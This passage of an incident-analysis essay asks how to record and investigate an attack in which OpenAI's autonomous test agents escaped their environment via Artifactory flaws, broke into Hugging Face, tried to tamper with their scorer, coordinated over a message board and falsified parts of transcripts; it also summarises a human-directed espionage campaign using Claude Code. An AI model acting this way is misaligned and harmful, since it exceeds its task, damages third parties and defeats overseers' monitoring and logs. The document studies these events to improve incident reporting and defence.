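| Took control of a machine inside OpenAI | Linux, through a flaw already public | CVE-2026-53362 |

The disclosure process for the Artifactory flaws worked much as it would have if a person had found them. JFrog is a CNA and assigns its own CVE identifiers for Artifactory. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company fixed the flaws for all customers after OpenAI reported them privately. OpenAI dates its first report to 6 July, and JFrog's advisory list shows 13 Artifactory vulnerabilities published on 27 July, with more in August.

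It is less clear how many of these flaws the agents found. Willison (2026) counts eight CVE identifiers credited to OpenAI in the release notes for one version of Artifactory. A news summary on the OECD's incident monitor reports nine flaws. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found that at least three of the July records name OpenAI researchers as reporters, and noted that neither company had confirmed which flaws the agents exploited.

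OpenAI later named one Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384, in its report, but the agents had used it only against OpenAI. JFrog rates the flaw medium severity and doesn't mention any exploitation in its one-line summary. Two July records, CVE-2026-65616 and CVE-2026-65617, closely resemble other flaws that OpenAI describes, though neither company states the connection on its page. Anyone who starts from these records will therefore struggle to connect them to the Hugging Face attack.

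Hugging Face could have requested CVE identifiers for the two flaws in its own service. A supplier can publish a CVE record for a hosted product it has already fixed, as happened with EchoLeak, and these two flaws had caused actual harm.

### Filing the attack

Anyone recording the attack itself must first decide which system was affected. Hugging Face is the obvious victim, but its dataset servers did ordinary data processing, and no model there malfunctioned. OpenAI was also a victim, and its evaluation system is the clearer example of an AI system whose integrity was at stake, because the agents took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and tried to tamper with the test. The agents also used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, so that customer could have a record as well. Several linked incident records would describe the attack better than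 one.

The attacker is harder to name. NIST's definition of an incident requires only that the event happened without lawful authority, so it applies without naming an attacker. VERIS records an actor, and Hugging Face could enter an outsider who hacked its servers, while OpenAI would have to choose between an inside attacker and its own error. Reports would be clearer if they recorded separately who ran the agents, which models they used, what task they had, and whether any person intended the result. In this attack, OpenAI ran the agents on two models for a security test, and no person intended the result.

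The agents' behaviour probably doesn't count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules, because nobody exploited a weakness in the models. The research model was also never available to the public, so flaws in it generally shouldn't get CVE identifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol is public, but OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, but they are a good reason not to assume that the model would behave the same way for customers.

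The behaviour counts as a flaw in Cattell and colleagues' wider sense, because it was unexpected and outside the models' intended use. It would be a "security incident" under FLARE-AI's opening questions, since harm has occurred and someone could use the same behaviour maliciously.

MITRE ATLAS could describe much of the attack, such as stealing credentials and moving between machines, though most of those steps would fit equally well in ATT&CK, MITRE's ordinary catalogue. ATLAS labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise", and neither label fits well because the attack began as an exercise for OpenAI and became an incident for Hugging Face.

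The practitioner taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues has more serious gaps, as its designers would expect, because it excludes attacks that only use AI as a tool and doesn't yet cover agents. Its intent field records whether somebody deliberately targeted an AI system, but for Hugging Face it would be more useful to record whether somebody deliberately used one. The form also has no field for the message board, so a description would have to go under comments.

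AICIE's common record suits this incident well, with fields for the developer, the system's autonomy, the involvement of several AI systems and the harm. A reader would learn from it that autonomous agents from OpenAI had harmed another company. As with ShadowRay, the techniques, CVE identifiers and indicators of compromise would have to go into free text. The field for steps to reproduce is also a problem, because a complete answer would give instructions for the attack.

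The OECD's public monitor has at least one related entry, a summary of the Artifactory flaws. *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), dated 31 August, treats the flaws as a source of plausible future harm because "no actual harm or incident has occurred yet". By then, OpenAI had published its account of how agents got out through Artifactory and broke into Hugging Face. The monitor builds its entries from news stories, partly with AI, so it may well list the break-in separately. But a researcher who counted only this entry would record a hazard, even though Hugging Face had already been attacked.

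### What changes when people direct the model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to be security testers.

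| Question | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | The human operators | The agents |
| What had people asked for? | Help with break-ins, disguised as testing | Solutions to security exercises |
| What went wrong with the model? | It accepted a false story | It went beyond its task |
| Who might do it again? | The same group, perhaps with another model | Agents with similar training or impossible tasks |
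| What should the developer change? | Detection of misuse, resistance to deception | Training, testing and containment |

A field for the level of autonomy would barely distinguish the espionage campaign from the Hugging Face attack, since a model did most of the work in each. The answers about targets and instructions differ more clearly, and they lead to different responses. Banning the group's accounts was a sensible response to the espionage campaign. After the Hugging Face attack there was no account to ban, so OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights.

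Intent matters much less to the victim. A stolen password needs replacing whether a spy or a confused agent took it. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began too late to cover this attack, but in a future one, a supplier could argue that the Act's term "malicious actor" excludes agents without a malicious operator. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, because other customers would be just as exposed.

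### What an investigation of agents needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to look for causes in cases like this. It borrows from aviation and other industries, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last mistake, and it sorts the causes into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples from the Hugging Face attack |
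|---|---|---|
| System factors | How developers trained and built the agent | Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing infrastructure |
| Contextual factors | The agent's task, tools and information | Impossible tasks, a shared package service, exposed credentials, other agents' messages |
| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A wrong assumption about the scorer; joining an attack recognised as out of scope |

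"Cognitive" is a label for observable faults here. Ezell and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Testing these explanations requires evidence that public databases rarely contain. When Ezell and colleagues applied their method to EchoLeak, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's text for the user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Each failure would need a different fix, but the logs that might have shown which one occurred weren't public.

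They recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system, any public documentation, and a description of each tool the agent could use, including the access that tool required. The report could also include activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers should keep complete inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, the state of its tools, and a history of changes to its training, and show these to investigators on request. For severe cases, investigators might need supervised access to the model itself. METR's visit to OpenAI was close to this arrangement.

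How long developers keep logs limits how far back an incident can be traced. Ezell and colleagues cite 30 days as Anthropic's default for users' inputs and outputs. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, so with a 30-day limit it would have had logs only from 20 June onward. The first message between agents was sent during a training run on 12 May, and the logs showing how the behaviour began would have been deleted.

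The logs aren't perfect evidence either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before its actions, which makes the reasoning valuable. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it saw didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both statements can be true if they concern different logs, so a report should state which logs it relies on and whether the agents could alter them.

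Neither Ezell and colleagues' framework nor the practitioner taxonomy is designed for 700 agents working together. METR describes one agent that sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. An analysis of any one agent would treat the assignments it received as part of its context and could miss how the agents were organised.

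Bieringer and colleagues' planned extension to agents will have to cover incidents in which many agents run on the same few models. They currently advise answering their 11 questions about the model for each agent, which for 700 agents would produce 7,700 answers, nearly all of them copies. One description of each of the two models would be enough, along with a new set of questions about the group, such as how many agents took part, how they communicated and which of them assigned work.

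According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to go further and establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower investigations first. This would fit security teams' existing practice of filing a short initial report followed by a longer one.

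### Whether an ordinary intrusion report would do

Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, calls the path of the attack "familiar". Untrusted data let the attacker run code on a server, and stolen credentials gave access to other servers. Elastic says its existing detection rules cover each stage. The company has a product to promote, but OpenAI partly agrees, writing in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the usual defences remain vital.

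Hugging Face's disclosure supports this view. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt its machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement before it knew which model was involved. The most distinctive part of its experience came when it used language models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company switched to an openly available model on its own computers. Other response teams would benefit from knowing this, and an ordinary report can include it.

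OpenAI's earlier handling of its own agents is evidence on the other side. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that Artifactory had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked credentials and reported the vulnerability to JFrog the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access through a different flaw on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face three days later.

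Most of this was quick and competent vulnerability management. But the responders focused on fixing a flaw in Artifactory, and the agents were still persistent and still shared their discoveries when they moved on to the next flaw. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the communication between agents at the time. It now plans to escalate such behaviour in its own right, because this behaviour doesn't always fit existing safety or security categories.

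The team needed a reason to regard its own test as an attacker, and a form that covers only outsiders and software flaws doesn't provide one. A defender of ordinary reporting could fairly blame the team's judgement rather than the categories, because if a human intruder had gained administrator access, the team would have looked for the intruder as well as repairing the software. A question as simple as "what was the attacker trying to do?" might have been enough.

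The August reports from OpenAI and METR added details about the impossible tasks, the rewards in training, the wrong assumption about the scorer and the coordination between agents. Hugging Face did not need these details to secure its servers. They are useful to developers who run similar tests, and only developers have the logs that contain them. An extra section on agents therefore belongs mainly in the developer's report, while the victim can file an ordinary report and cite the same case number.
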